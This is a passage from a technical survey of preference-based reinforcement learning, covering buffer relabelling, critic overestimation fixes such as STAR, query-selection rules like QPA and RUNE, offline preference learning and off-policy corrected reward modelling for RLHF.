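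The original experiments also tested PEBBLE's components on four-legged walking with 1,400 queries. Off-policy learning performed substantially better with relabelling than when it kept the old rewards. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster and the final policy better. The test covered only one task, so the size of either effect on other tasks is uncertain.

Muslimani and Taylor later ran a narrower test on two-legged walking. Their method adds transitions from a poor policy to the buffer with a reward of zero, and the reward model normally relabels them along with the rest of the buffer. Performance suffered when they left those rewards at zero for the whole run, probably because some of the poor behaviour deserves more than zero and only relabelling can correct that. The teacher in this test gave scores instead of comparisons, but an outdated reward should affect the critic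 in the same way.

PEBBLE also needs many labels to match SAC. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested PEBBLE on the same three locomotion tasks with 100 to 1,000 labels, and it reached only 70% of the performance of SAC with the true reward. On three robot-arm tasks, with 100 to 4,000 labels, it reached 36%.

### What relabelling does not repair

Relabelling corrects the rewards in the buffer, but it doesn't change the critic's weights, which the critic learned from the old rewards. After a feedback session, the target combines a new reward with the target network's old estimate of the next state's value. In the example above, the corrected target of 4.75 still relies on the value of 5, which the critic learned from outdated rewards.

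This error fades slowly. Without the approximations of a neural network, if each round of training updated the value of every state and action once, using the values from the previous round, it would multiply the largest error by at most 0.99, the discount factor. In the worst case, an initial error of 50 would take 69 rounds to halve and about 390 to fall below 1. An actual critic learns from random batches and a lagging target network, so one such round corresponds to many updates.

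A more drastic remedy is to discard the critic and train a new one on the relabelled buffer. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides some evidence that this is practical. The primacy bias is an agent's tendency to overfit its earliest experience and learn less from what comes later. Periodically resetting SAC's networks, but not its buffer, reduced the bias, and performance recovered quickly after each reset. Even on cheetah running, where the bias was not a problem, the agent needed only a few thousand steps to return to its earlier level. These experiments used programmed rewards. Outdated rewards are an additional reason to reset a critic, but the new critic can only be as good as the reward model that labels the buffer.

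The reward model trains on a few hundred or thousand labelled segments but has to score everything the agent does, including behaviour unlike any segment the teacher has seen. Relabelling the buffer with the newest model spreads its mistakes as thoroughly as its corrections. Because the policy is trained to maximise predicted reward, it tends to find behaviour that the model scores too high. Scores that are too low are less likely to be discovered, because the agent avoids the behaviour and gathers no new clips of it.

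Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that reward models were reliable on behaviour similar to their training data but not on new behaviour the policy tried. Reward errors on behaviour close to the current policy did the most direct damage, because the next policy update depends on those scores. Their method has the agent explore poorly covered regions near its current behaviour, then queries the teacher on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar segments. On continuous control tasks, it made better use of both labels and experience than the methods they compared it with.

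A good final policy can hide these weaknesses. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used reward models learned alongside one policy to train new policies from scratch, and some of the new policies failed. A reward model that changes during training only has to guide the agent from its current behaviour, so the last version may not retain everything the agent learned from earlier ones. The severity of the failures depended on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data.

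Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, concentrate their queries on segments that the current policy is likely to produce. Used alone, this sampling can make the reward model overfit early labels, so that the critic overestimates values. They therefore use the critic's outputs to decide when to reset a reward model and its critic together. The complete method performed better than earlier ones on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

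### Curbing overestimated values

STAR keeps the networks and changes what they learn. It separately corrects two sources of inflated values that Bai and colleagues identify. The reward model becomes too confident about the few labels it has, and the critic relies on estimates for actions the agent has never tried.

The correction for the reward model softens the labels, so that training stops widening the gap between two segments even if the teacher never errs. STAR replaces the target probabilities (1, 0) with (1 − ε, ε), where ε is a small number. The loss for a single query is then lowest when the predicted probability of the better segment is exactly 1 − ε, which means a gap of

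$$S_{\text{better}} - S_{\text{worse}} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap between the two segments' sums is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. If the model gives the better segment a probability of 95% and ε is 0.1, training pushes the sums closer together. Over segments of 50 steps, a gap of 4.6 is an average difference of 0.09 per step, while the tanh bound alone would allow a difference of 2 per step.

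Even ε = 0.01 improved performance noticeably. Tasks with fewer labels benefited from larger values of ε, which fits the explanation that the softer labels reduce overfitting. If ε is too large, it biases the reward model by understating real differences between segments.

The correction for the policy uses a second, more cautious critic. In the ordinary target, the current policy chooses the next action $a'$, and the agent may never have tried that action in that state. Nothing in the buffer then checks the critic's estimate, and the policy favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. The cautious critic $Q_\xi$ learns only from actions that the buffer contains. It values the next state with a soft maximum over those actions:

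$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,e^{Q_\xi(s,a)/\beta}\,\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the buffer and β is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. If the buffer contains two actions with values 1 and 3 equally often, the result is 2.93 for β = 0.1, 2.43 for β = 1 and 2.05 for β = 10. A small β thus gives nearly the value of the best stored action and a large β nearly the average.

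From the cautious critic STAR derives a reference policy $\hat\pi$, which chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q_\xi(s,a)}$. The agent's policy then maximises the ordinary critic's estimate minus a penalty for departing from the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\left[\,Q_\theta(s,a)\,\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent can still choose an untried action, but only if the ordinary critic's value estimate for it is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

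Bai and colleagues prove a related result for problems with finitely many states and actions. A critic restricted to stored actions converges to values no higher than the optimal ones, and reaches the optimal values if the data cover every state and action. They take the reward as given in the proof. If the reward model scores a stored action too highly, even this critic's values will include that error.

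In the experiments, STAR also relabelled the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. The tests covered three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs per task and an error-free scripted teacher. Relative to SAC trained on the true reward, STAR scored 0.94 on average, MRN 0.70 and PEBBLE 0.53. MRN, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, trains the reward model partly for its effect on the critic. Because the scores are relative to SAC's performance, an agent can score near 1 and still fail some attempts. In the test of its components, for example, STAR opened the window in only 65% of attempts.

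STAR builds on TD3, an off-policy algorithm related to SAC, whereas PEBBLE uses SAC. Removing STAR's components one at a time therefore tests the two corrections more cleanly than comparing STAR with other methods. The table gives the return for cheetah running and the success rate for the robot arm.

| Task | STAR | Without softened labels | Without the policy penalty | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
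| Cheetah running | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Opening a window | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

Each correction helps on its own, and the policy penalty helps somewhat more than the softened labels on all three tasks. With five runs per setting, this ranking is less certain than the benefit of using both.

Bai and colleagues also measured the overestimation on cheetah running by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the return the policy earned under the true reward. MRN overestimated by 25%, STAR by 7%, and SURF, a variant of PEBBLE in which the reward model labels additional pairs itself, by 32%. These figures support the explanation but may not measure the critic's error alone. The critic predicts sums of learned rewards, which can differ in scale from the true ones, so a reward model with inflated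 scores would produce a gap even if the critic were perfect.

### Relabelling in recent work

Later methods have mostly added to PEBBLE's procedure instead of replacing it. *PRIMT* (2025), which obtains its labels from AI models, builds every method in its comparison on PEBBLE and relabels the buffer whenever the reward model changes. Because all the methods relabel, the comparison does not measure how much relabelling contributes.

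The procedure also works with other off-policy learners and outside robotics. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a controller for traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. Every five simulated seconds, the controller chooses which of four traffic streams gets a green light. With only four actions, it needs no separate policy network, so they used deep Q-learning (DQN), in which the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value.

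The controller had to let many vehicles through while keeping carbon emissions low. A language model read descriptions of two traffic situations and judged which better served that goal. Every 5,000 steps, the program selected 1,024 pairs for labelling, updated the reward model and relabelled the buffer. A run used about 20,000 labels. The program discarded 44% of them because they were marked as uncertain or showed no difference between the two situations.

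For the first 20,000 steps, the controller learned more slowly than controllers with fixed, programmed rewards. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the changing reward was responsible, which is plausible because relabelling leaves the critic with outdated values after every session. But an inaccurate early reward model would also slow learning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. After about 40,000 steps, the controller did better than those trained on throughput or emissions alone. It nearly matched one trained on a weighted sum of the two, with similar throughput but emissions of about 65 grams per second rather than 60. The researchers had chosen the weights for that sum by trying nine settings and inspecting the resulting traffic.

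## Choosing which clips to compare and when to ask

A teacher can label only a few dozen or a few hundred pairs of segments in a feedback session, but the replay buffer contains far more. After 10,000 steps of a task with 1,000-step episodes, the buffer holds about 9,500 50-step segments, which form 45 million pairs. A selection rule determines which pairs the teacher sees.

### The selection rules

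The simplest rule, uniform sampling, picks pairs of clips at random. The other rules that Lee and colleagues compared in B-Pref draw a larger random batch of candidate pairs and then select some of them.

Ensemble disagreement uses the several networks that make up the reward model. Each network predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer the second segment, and the rule keeps the pairs for which these predictions vary most. Entropy sampling needs only one prediction per pair. It keeps the pairs with the highest value of

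$$H(P) = -P_1 \log_2 P_1 - P_2 \log_2 P_2$$

which is 1 bit for a prediction of 50% and 0.29 bits for one of 95%.

Disagreement and entropy can rank pairs differently. Suppose three networks predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the teacher will prefer the first segment in one pair, and all predict 50% for another pair. The variance is 0.107 for the first pair and zero for the second, so the disagreement rule ranks the first higher. The average prediction is 50% for both, so entropy computed from the average is the same. But all three networks may predict 50% for the second pair because its segments are equally good, in which case a label adds little.

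Coverage sampling selects a varied set of queries without using the predictions. It joins the states of both segments in each candidate query into one vector and measures the distances between these vectors. It chooses queries one at a time so that no candidate is far from the nearest chosen one. Hybrid rules apply coverage sampling only to the most uncertain candidates, which avoids many nearly identical questions in one session.

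Lee and colleagues tested these rules using PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs per setting. Disagreement and entropy gave the best results. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and made selection slower.

They also counted how often each rule led a scripted teacher to answer "equal", which it does when two clips are nearly tied. The uncertainty-based rules produced more of these answers than the others, but also led to higher returns. An "equal" answer is still useful. In the example above, it would pull the predictions of 10% and 90% towards 50%.

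This comparison covers a single task, and other evidence suggests a smaller benefit. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, compared uniform sampling with an entropy rule that had ten times as many candidates to choose from. The entropy rule brought a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more than which segments it contained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that uncertainty-based rules often do better than random selection. It adds that a query should also be relevant to the current policy, easy to answer and different from the other queries, and that a person shouldn't have to wait long for it.

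### How many queries to ask at each session

PEBBLE uses the same number of queries in every session. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. started with more queries and reduced the number over time, roughly in proportion to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the current time step and $T$ is the episode length. Lee et al. compared both schedules with a third that increases the number, roughly in proportion to $(T+t)/T$.

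For the same total number of queries, the decreasing schedule made the first session twice as large as under the constant schedule, and the increasing one made it half as large. With an error-free teacher and ten runs per setting, neither brought a large gain in most environments. Their advantages may roughly cancel, because early labels influence everything the agent learns afterwards and late labels concern better behaviour.

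### Queries about behaviour the agent has abandoned

The uncertainty-based rules select the queries that should most improve the reward model overall. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is often the wrong aim. The reward model's predictions may be very uncertain for two old clips of a robot flailing on the ground, but labelling those clips hardly helps a robot that already walks. They call this mismatch between the queries and the current policy's behaviour query-policy misalignment.

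The first demonstration used a small navigation task, in which an agent crosses a square as fast as it can. The teacher answered eight queries, one per session, about segments of five steps. Uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling both selected mostly segments from places that the current policy didn't visit. The agent did considerably better when the queries were about its latest moves.

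On three locomotion tasks, Hu and colleagues also measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries and much higher for recent ones. Switching PEBBLE to recent queries, with no other change, clearly improved its returns on all three.

A bound on the critic's error helps explain this:

$$\lVert Q^\pi_r - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

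The left side is the average gap between the policy's true value and the critic's estimate. On the right, ε is the reward model's average error and α is the critic's error in learning from that reward model. All three are averages over the states and actions that the current policy visits, so reward errors elsewhere don't appear. The proof assumes that the mix of visited states stays the same from one step to the next. It also doesn't establish whether the reward model undervalues some better behaviour that the policy never produces.

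### Recent queries and a hybrid replay buffer

The remedy, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE.

1. Queries come at random from the most recent episodes, ten of them in most tasks. This rule needs no measure of disagreement, so QPA uses a single reward network instead of three.
2. Half of each training batch for the agent comes from these recent episodes and half from the whole buffer. This *hybrid replay* trains the critic more often where the reward model has fresh labels. It ends after the last feedback session.
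3. Each labelled pair of 50-step segments yields 20 pairs of shorter clips, which inherit its label.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, using an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per setting. The table gives average final returns for locomotion and success rates for the robot arm. SAC learned from the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
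| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
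| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA has the highest score of the three methods in every row, but some differences are uncertain. On four-legged walking, the standard deviation between runs was about 300 for both PEBBLE and QPA. The gains on the robot arm are also well within the variation between runs. The evidence is strongest for two-legged walking, where QPA's return was 3.3 times PEBBLE's with 60 labels but only 1.5 times with 150.

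Component tests showed that recent queries helped and that combining them with hybrid replay was essential to the full result. The shorter clips helped in most cases. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, to train the reward model on a wider range of behavior, performance fell. The best number of recent episodes depends on the task. Fifty was too many for four-legged running, but the robot-arm tasks used 30 or 60. With very few episodes, the two segments in a pair may be too similar to teach the reward model much.

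These results limit the ways in which old experience is worth reusing. Old transitions, once relabelled, remain useful for training the critic, but old segments are a poor choice for new queries if the agent no longer behaves as it did in them. The reward model still trains on all the earlier labels.

The PEBBLE runs in this comparison drew their queries from only the latest 100 episodes, so the experiments compared queries about fairly recent behaviour with queries about very recent behaviour. In the walking and cheetah tasks, feedback sessions were 20,000 steps apart and QPA drew from the latest ten episodes, which lasted 10,000 steps, so every QPA query concerned behaviour since the previous session.

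Recent queries cover a narrower range of behaviour, which could worsen the failures that McKinney and colleagues saw when they reused a reward model to train a new policy. Hu and colleagues evaluated only the agent trained alongside the reward model.

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines recency with the older criteria. It favours queries that are relevant to the current policy and about which the reward model is uncertain, then uses clustering to filter out near-duplicates. With equal budgets, it outperformed earlier methods on a range of locomotion and robot-arm tasks, and it also coped with teachers that make mistakes.

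### Exploring where the reward model is uncertain

A selection rule can only choose among clips that the agent has already produced. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the ensemble's disagreement to influence what the agent does. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus to the learned reward:

$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

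The first term is the average of the networks' scores, and the second is their standard deviation multiplied by $\beta_t$. This weight starts at 0.05 and decays at a rate ρ between 0.001 and 0.00001 per step, so it halves every 700 to 69,000 steps. If three networks score a step at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the agent receives 0.4 plus an initial bonus of about 0.01. After each feedback session, the program relabels the rewards and bonuses in the buffer.

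Unlike PEBBLE's initial exploration reward, RUNE's bonus directs the agent to behaviour whose value is still unclear from the labels. On the robot-arm tasks, several bonuses for unfamiliar states also made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE's bonus helped most.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per setting. With the smaller of two label budgets, RUNE raised PEBBLE's final success rate on all six tasks they reported. The rate rose from 80% to 100% for closing a door with 500 labels, and from 64% to 80% for unlocking one with 2,500 labels. The door-closing gain reflects a single run, because PEBBLE failed completely in one of its five runs and succeeded in the others. With the larger budgets, PEBBLE already reached 100% on two tasks without RUNE, so RUNE could not raise its final success rate on them.

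Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, extend this idea to planning. Their agent learns to predict the next state and uses these predictions to try out action sequences in imagination. It gives each imagined sequence of $K$ steps the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu_r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d\right)+\gamma^K\left(\mu_q+\lambda_q\sigma_q\right)$$

where $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward at each step and $\mu_q$ the predicted value after the last one. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the next state and the value, and training adjusts their weights λ automatically. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. This is *optimistic* planning, because uncertainty raises a sequence's score. The query rule is optimistic too. It ranks pairs from the whole buffer and favours those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty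 about that reward. Once the feedback budget is spent, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy.

On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over a million training steps. RUNE averaged 60.8%, and a version of UBP2 without optimism averaged 62.6%. Because these averages cover all of training, they depend on how quickly each method learned as well as how well it performed at the end.

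When components were removed one at a time, the average fell to 69.3% without optimistic query selection and to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertain next states. It fell only to 75.5% without the reward-uncertainty bonus, the component most like RUNE. The choice of queries therefore mattered more here than rewarding the agent for reward uncertainty. Nabail and colleagues search the whole buffer for queries, which seems to conflict with the evidence for drawing queries from recent experience. They also favour high predicted reward, which may resolve part of the conflict by steering queries towards behaviour that the planner is likely to choose next.

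### Estimating how much an answer would teach

*Information gain* measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the reward model. With $M$ plausible reward models, it is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} P^{(m)}\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(P^{(m)}\right)$$

The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the true reward model were known, since the teacher's choice is partly random. The gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for the three networks that predict 10%, 50% and 90%, and zero for three networks that all predict 50%.

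A good estimate needs many plausible reward models, and training a large ensemble takes a lot of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this by varying a network's weights along only 200 directions. The method keeps a normal distribution over positions in this smaller space and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard way to track an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. It can then draw 100 reward models from the distribution without training each one.

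The experiments covered twelve tasks with recorded experience, using 60 noisy scripted labels per task. The method predicted unseen labels as well as or better than four alternatives and trained about five times as fast as an ensemble. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random queries with all five methods; disagreement and entropy each did worse than random queries with at least one. However, policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well, so better predictions of the teacher's answers did not lead to better behaviour.

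*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) aims queries at gaps in earlier teaching. The robot starts with demonstrations and a reward that is a weighted sum of named features, such as a coffee cup's distance from a laptop or from a person. A person demonstrating the task may pay attention to the laptop and forget about the bystander. The program detects which features the demonstrations covered poorly and discards the resulting estimates of their weights. It keeps the estimates for well-covered features and pushes the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. It then uses information gain to select pairs of clips that differ in the poorly covered features, and the robot can tell the teacher which feature to watch.

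In simulation, this starting point improved reward recovery over standard information-gain queries by 13.0% after five queries. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four queries. In a study with twelve people, who answered ten queries per task, the corrected starting point and the explanations each helped, and they worked best together. The program received the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the effect of a wrong diagnosis. Explanations can also stop being useful. In simulations with one neglected feature, continuing to ask only about that feature eventually made the result worse, because the answers no longer showed how to weigh it against the others.

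### Informative queries and reliable answers

Most of these experiments used a teacher that never errs, however small the difference in reward. A teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry model errs more often on close pairs. It chooses the worse segment 45% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.2, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. A majority vote over 101 independent answers about the closer pair would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 95% for a single answer about the other pair.

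Pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards have the highest entropy, so if the teacher makes more mistakes on close comparisons, entropy sampling tends to select the queries on which the teacher is least reliable. But an easy query is useless if the reward model already predicts the answer. The best queries are easy for the teacher but hard for the reward model. Selecting queries by information gain favours these to some extent. If two networks put the chance that the teacher prefers the first clip at 5% and 95%, the gain is 0.71 bits. If they put it at 45% and 55%, the gain is only 0.007 bits, although the average prediction is 50% in both cases.

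This protection depends on the networks' estimates. Two networks can disagree confidently about segments that are almost equal, and forcing the teacher to choose then produces a nearly random label. Letting the teacher answer "equal" or skip the query reduces the damage.

Queries drawn from the policy's latest episodes can add to the problem, because those episodes become more alike as the policy converges and their differences in reward shrink. The main tests of QPA could not show this effect because their teacher made no errors. QPA still learned better than PEBBLE in a small test on cheetah running, where two people gave 100 labels and could skip hard pairs.

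*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selects queries meant to be both clear and informative. Using recorded experience, it learns to represent each segment as a list of numbers, so that segments the teacher could tell apart lie far from each other and those the teacher could not compare lie close together. It uses these distances to filter out pairs that are probably ambiguous, then picks the remaining pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most.

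CLARIFY was tested on nine tasks with a scripted teacher that skips pairs of similar segments, at two skip rates and with six runs per setting. It did better than five earlier methods in 17 of the 18 settings. At the higher skip rate, it opened a drawer in 79% of attempts, compared with 47% for OPRL, an earlier method that selects by disagreement alone. People also found the segments in its queries easier to tell apart.

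### Small and large budgets

Whether a label budget is small depends on the task. QPA reached 91% of SAC's return on two-legged walking with 150 labels, but only 16% on the humanoid with 5,000. If agents trained with twice the labels do much better, the budget is small for that task.

With a small budget, it is reasonable to start by drawing random pairs from the latest ten or so episodes and taking half of each training batch from those same episodes. If the clips look too similar, the program should draw on more episodes. Equal-sized sessions are good enough. A human teacher should be able to answer "equal" or skip a pair, and if someone knows which aspect of the task earlier teaching missed, the question should mention it. Among the uncertainty-based rules, information gain and disagreement are safer than entropy when the teacher makes mistakes.

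With a large budget, the selection rule matters less, and uniform sampling from fairly recent experience is a sensible default. An exploration bonus such as RUNE's is worth trying if the agent keeps producing the same behaviour, because no selection rule can find a useful comparison in a buffer of near-identical clips. A large budget also allows some queries about older or unusual behaviour. These queries may slow the current agent's progress a little, but they are worth including if the reward model will later train other agents.

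## Learning the reward separately from the policy, and the alternatives

In the loop described so far, the reward model and the policy are separate networks that learn in turn. A program can separate the stages further by collecting all the behaviour before anyone labels it, or by training the policy without letting it act in the environment. Each option has a different benefit, but both raise the risk that the reward model will have to score behaviour unlike anything the teacher judged.

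### Three separations

Fitting the reward separately from the policy means that the reward model needs only labelled segments, and the learner needs only the reward model's scores. A researcher can therefore replace SAC with another algorithm without asking the teacher for more labels, or train several policies from one set of labels. This works less well if the labels all concern one agent's behaviour. McKinney and colleagues found that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail to train another.

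Collecting behaviour separately from labelling it saves annotators' time. Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024) point out in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* that annotators in an interactive run spend most of their time waiting for the agent to produce clips. If the clips already exist, many people can label them in parallel, and engineers can rerun the later stages without calling the annotators back.

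In fully offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. The dataset often contains a few labelled pairs and much more unlabelled behaviour. Offline learning suits physical robots and other settings where trial and error is slow or dangerous. But the agent can't test whether an action with a high estimated value is good, so offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A common choice is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains its critic only on actions in the data.

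Even with fixed data, the teacher may not be able to finish early, because some offline methods choose each query using the previous answers, which makes the teacher wait between questions. Conversely, an agent can learn by acting in the environment even if all the labels concern older recordings.

### Exploring before anyone names the task

Labelling behaviour after collecting it works only if the behaviour shows the differences the teacher cares about. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what to collect before anyone has specified the task. Their algorithm has four steps.

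1. The agent explores and learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. The program uses this model to choose pairs of policies, then runs each pair once and stores the results.
2. People label all the pairs.
3. The program fits a reward to the labels.
4. The program finds the best policy for that reward.

The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as speed or energy use, with unknown weights. A label then gives information only about features in which the two runs differ. If $\phi(\pi)$ is the list of feature totals that a policy should produce, the program chooses the pair that maximises

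$$\left\lVert \phi(\pi^0)-\phi(\pi^1)\right\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

where the matrix Σ records the differences that earlier pairs already cover. If those pairs differed mainly in speed, the next pair might have similar speeds but use different amounts of energy. No label influences these choices, so the same runs can serve many tasks, although each task needs its own labels.

To come within ε of the best policy's return, the algorithm needs a number of labels of the order

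$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithms and factors such as the length of a run. An earlier interactive algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues has a bound with an extra term, $|S|^2|A|d/\varepsilon^2$, for an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, because it collects a label with every new pair of runs. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 features, the numerator of the extra term is 200 million, while $\kappa^2d^2$ can be as low as about 10,000. The agent still needs as many runs as before, but people no longer have to label them all. These are upper bounds, so they show how the requirements grow and don't predict the saving in a real project.

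The quantity κ measures how hard it is to recover rewards from answers. If the total rewards of two runs can differ by up to $r_{\max}$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$\kappa = 2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$$

This factor is 5.1 for a maximum difference of 1 and 150 for a maximum difference of 5, an increase that raises the bound on the number of labels almost 900-fold. When one run is far better, the teacher's answer is nearly certain and gives little information about how much better it is. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, where the differences are usually much smaller because a good policy can recover from most single mistakes.

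The guarantee depends on knowing the right features, having an accurate model of the environment and having a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model. A neural reward model starts without known features. PEBBLE's exploration phase resembles the first step, but PEBBLE keeps collecting preferences on new behaviour as the agent improves, which is sensible when nobody can verify that the early clips covered everything relevant.

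### When the reward model falls behind the policy

Reward fitting minimises errors in predicting the teacher's answers. But the policy's quality depends on the scores of the actions it has to choose between, and those actions may be far from any in the labelled clips. Query-policy misalignment is the same problem in query selection.

A reward model trained only on early behaviour can mislead the agent later. When Christiano and colleagues asked all the queries at the start of training, their Pong agents ended up playing endless rallies. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A reward model could predict the labels on such clips well by distinguishing misses from returns, but an agent that maximises this reward has no reason to win the rally.

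Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure on Pusher, where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. In the recordings, the arm was already near the cylinder, but a new agent's arm moved all over the workspace. The reward model was fitted only to labels on the recordings, so it could not rank the new agent's behaviour, and the agent performed poorly.

The method adds *virtual preferences*, artificial labels that rate recorded steps above the agent's own. It keeps generating these labels as the policy changes, so the reward model always trains on some current behaviour. This did better than the offline labels alone on six of seven tasks. The artificial labels become wrong once the agent surpasses the recordings, so the method also estimates how reliable each one is.

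### Reweighting old labels

Training a language model from human feedback raises the same problem. The reward model usually learns from comparisons of an initial model's answers. As the language model trains on the reward, its answers change, and the reward model's scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited labels on the initial model's answers may not solve this. If the reward model can't match people's preferences everywhere, fitting makes it most accurate on the answers that the initial model often gave. Their method fits it again with more weight on the labelled pairs that the current model would be likely to produce:

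$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a^+)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^+)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a^-)}$$

Here $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to give each answer, the pair counts nine times as much, with no new labels needed.

A billion-parameter language model trained in the ordinary way to summarise online posts beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model in place of people. The corrected method, which fitted the reward model three times, raised this to 73.6%. It also won when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied both the training labels and the final judgements.

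The reweighting may explain only part of the gain. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into 1.02. They also change the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, so that it measures distance from the latest model. In a separate test with one run per setting, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

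Applying the method to robots would be harder because it needs the old policy's probability for every labelled action, and a buffer may hold clips from hundreds of policies. Reweighting also can't add a kind of behaviour that the labelled clips lack. If no clip shows a won point, for example, no set of weights will train the reward model to score one highly.

### Fitting the reward through the critic

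Another response is to let the policy's learning influence the reward model. In *Meta-Reward-Net* (MRN), Liu, Bai and colleagues judge a reward partly by the critic trained on it. They use *bi-level optimisation*, in which an inner problem trains the critic on the current reward and an outer problem adjusts the reward so that the resulting critic agrees with the teacher. Each round works as follows.

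1. The program copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards.
2. The copy predicts the teacher's labels. Its value for the first state and action of each segment takes the place of the segment's summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The program calculates how a change in the rewards would have changed the copy's predictions, and adjusts the reward model to improve them.
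4. The real critic and the policy train on the adjusted rewards.

Step 3 raises the reward for an action if a higher value for that action would make the critic agree more with the teacher. The reward model is also still trained on the labels as usual, because the critic can agree with the teacher even when the rewards don't fit the labels.

Step 2 involves a questionable approximation. The teacher judges only a segment, but the critic's value covers everything that may happen after the segment's first action. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 60% of the weight in an infinite-horizon return falls beyond the end of a 50-step segment. The value also reflects later actions chosen by the current policy, although an older policy may have produced the segment.

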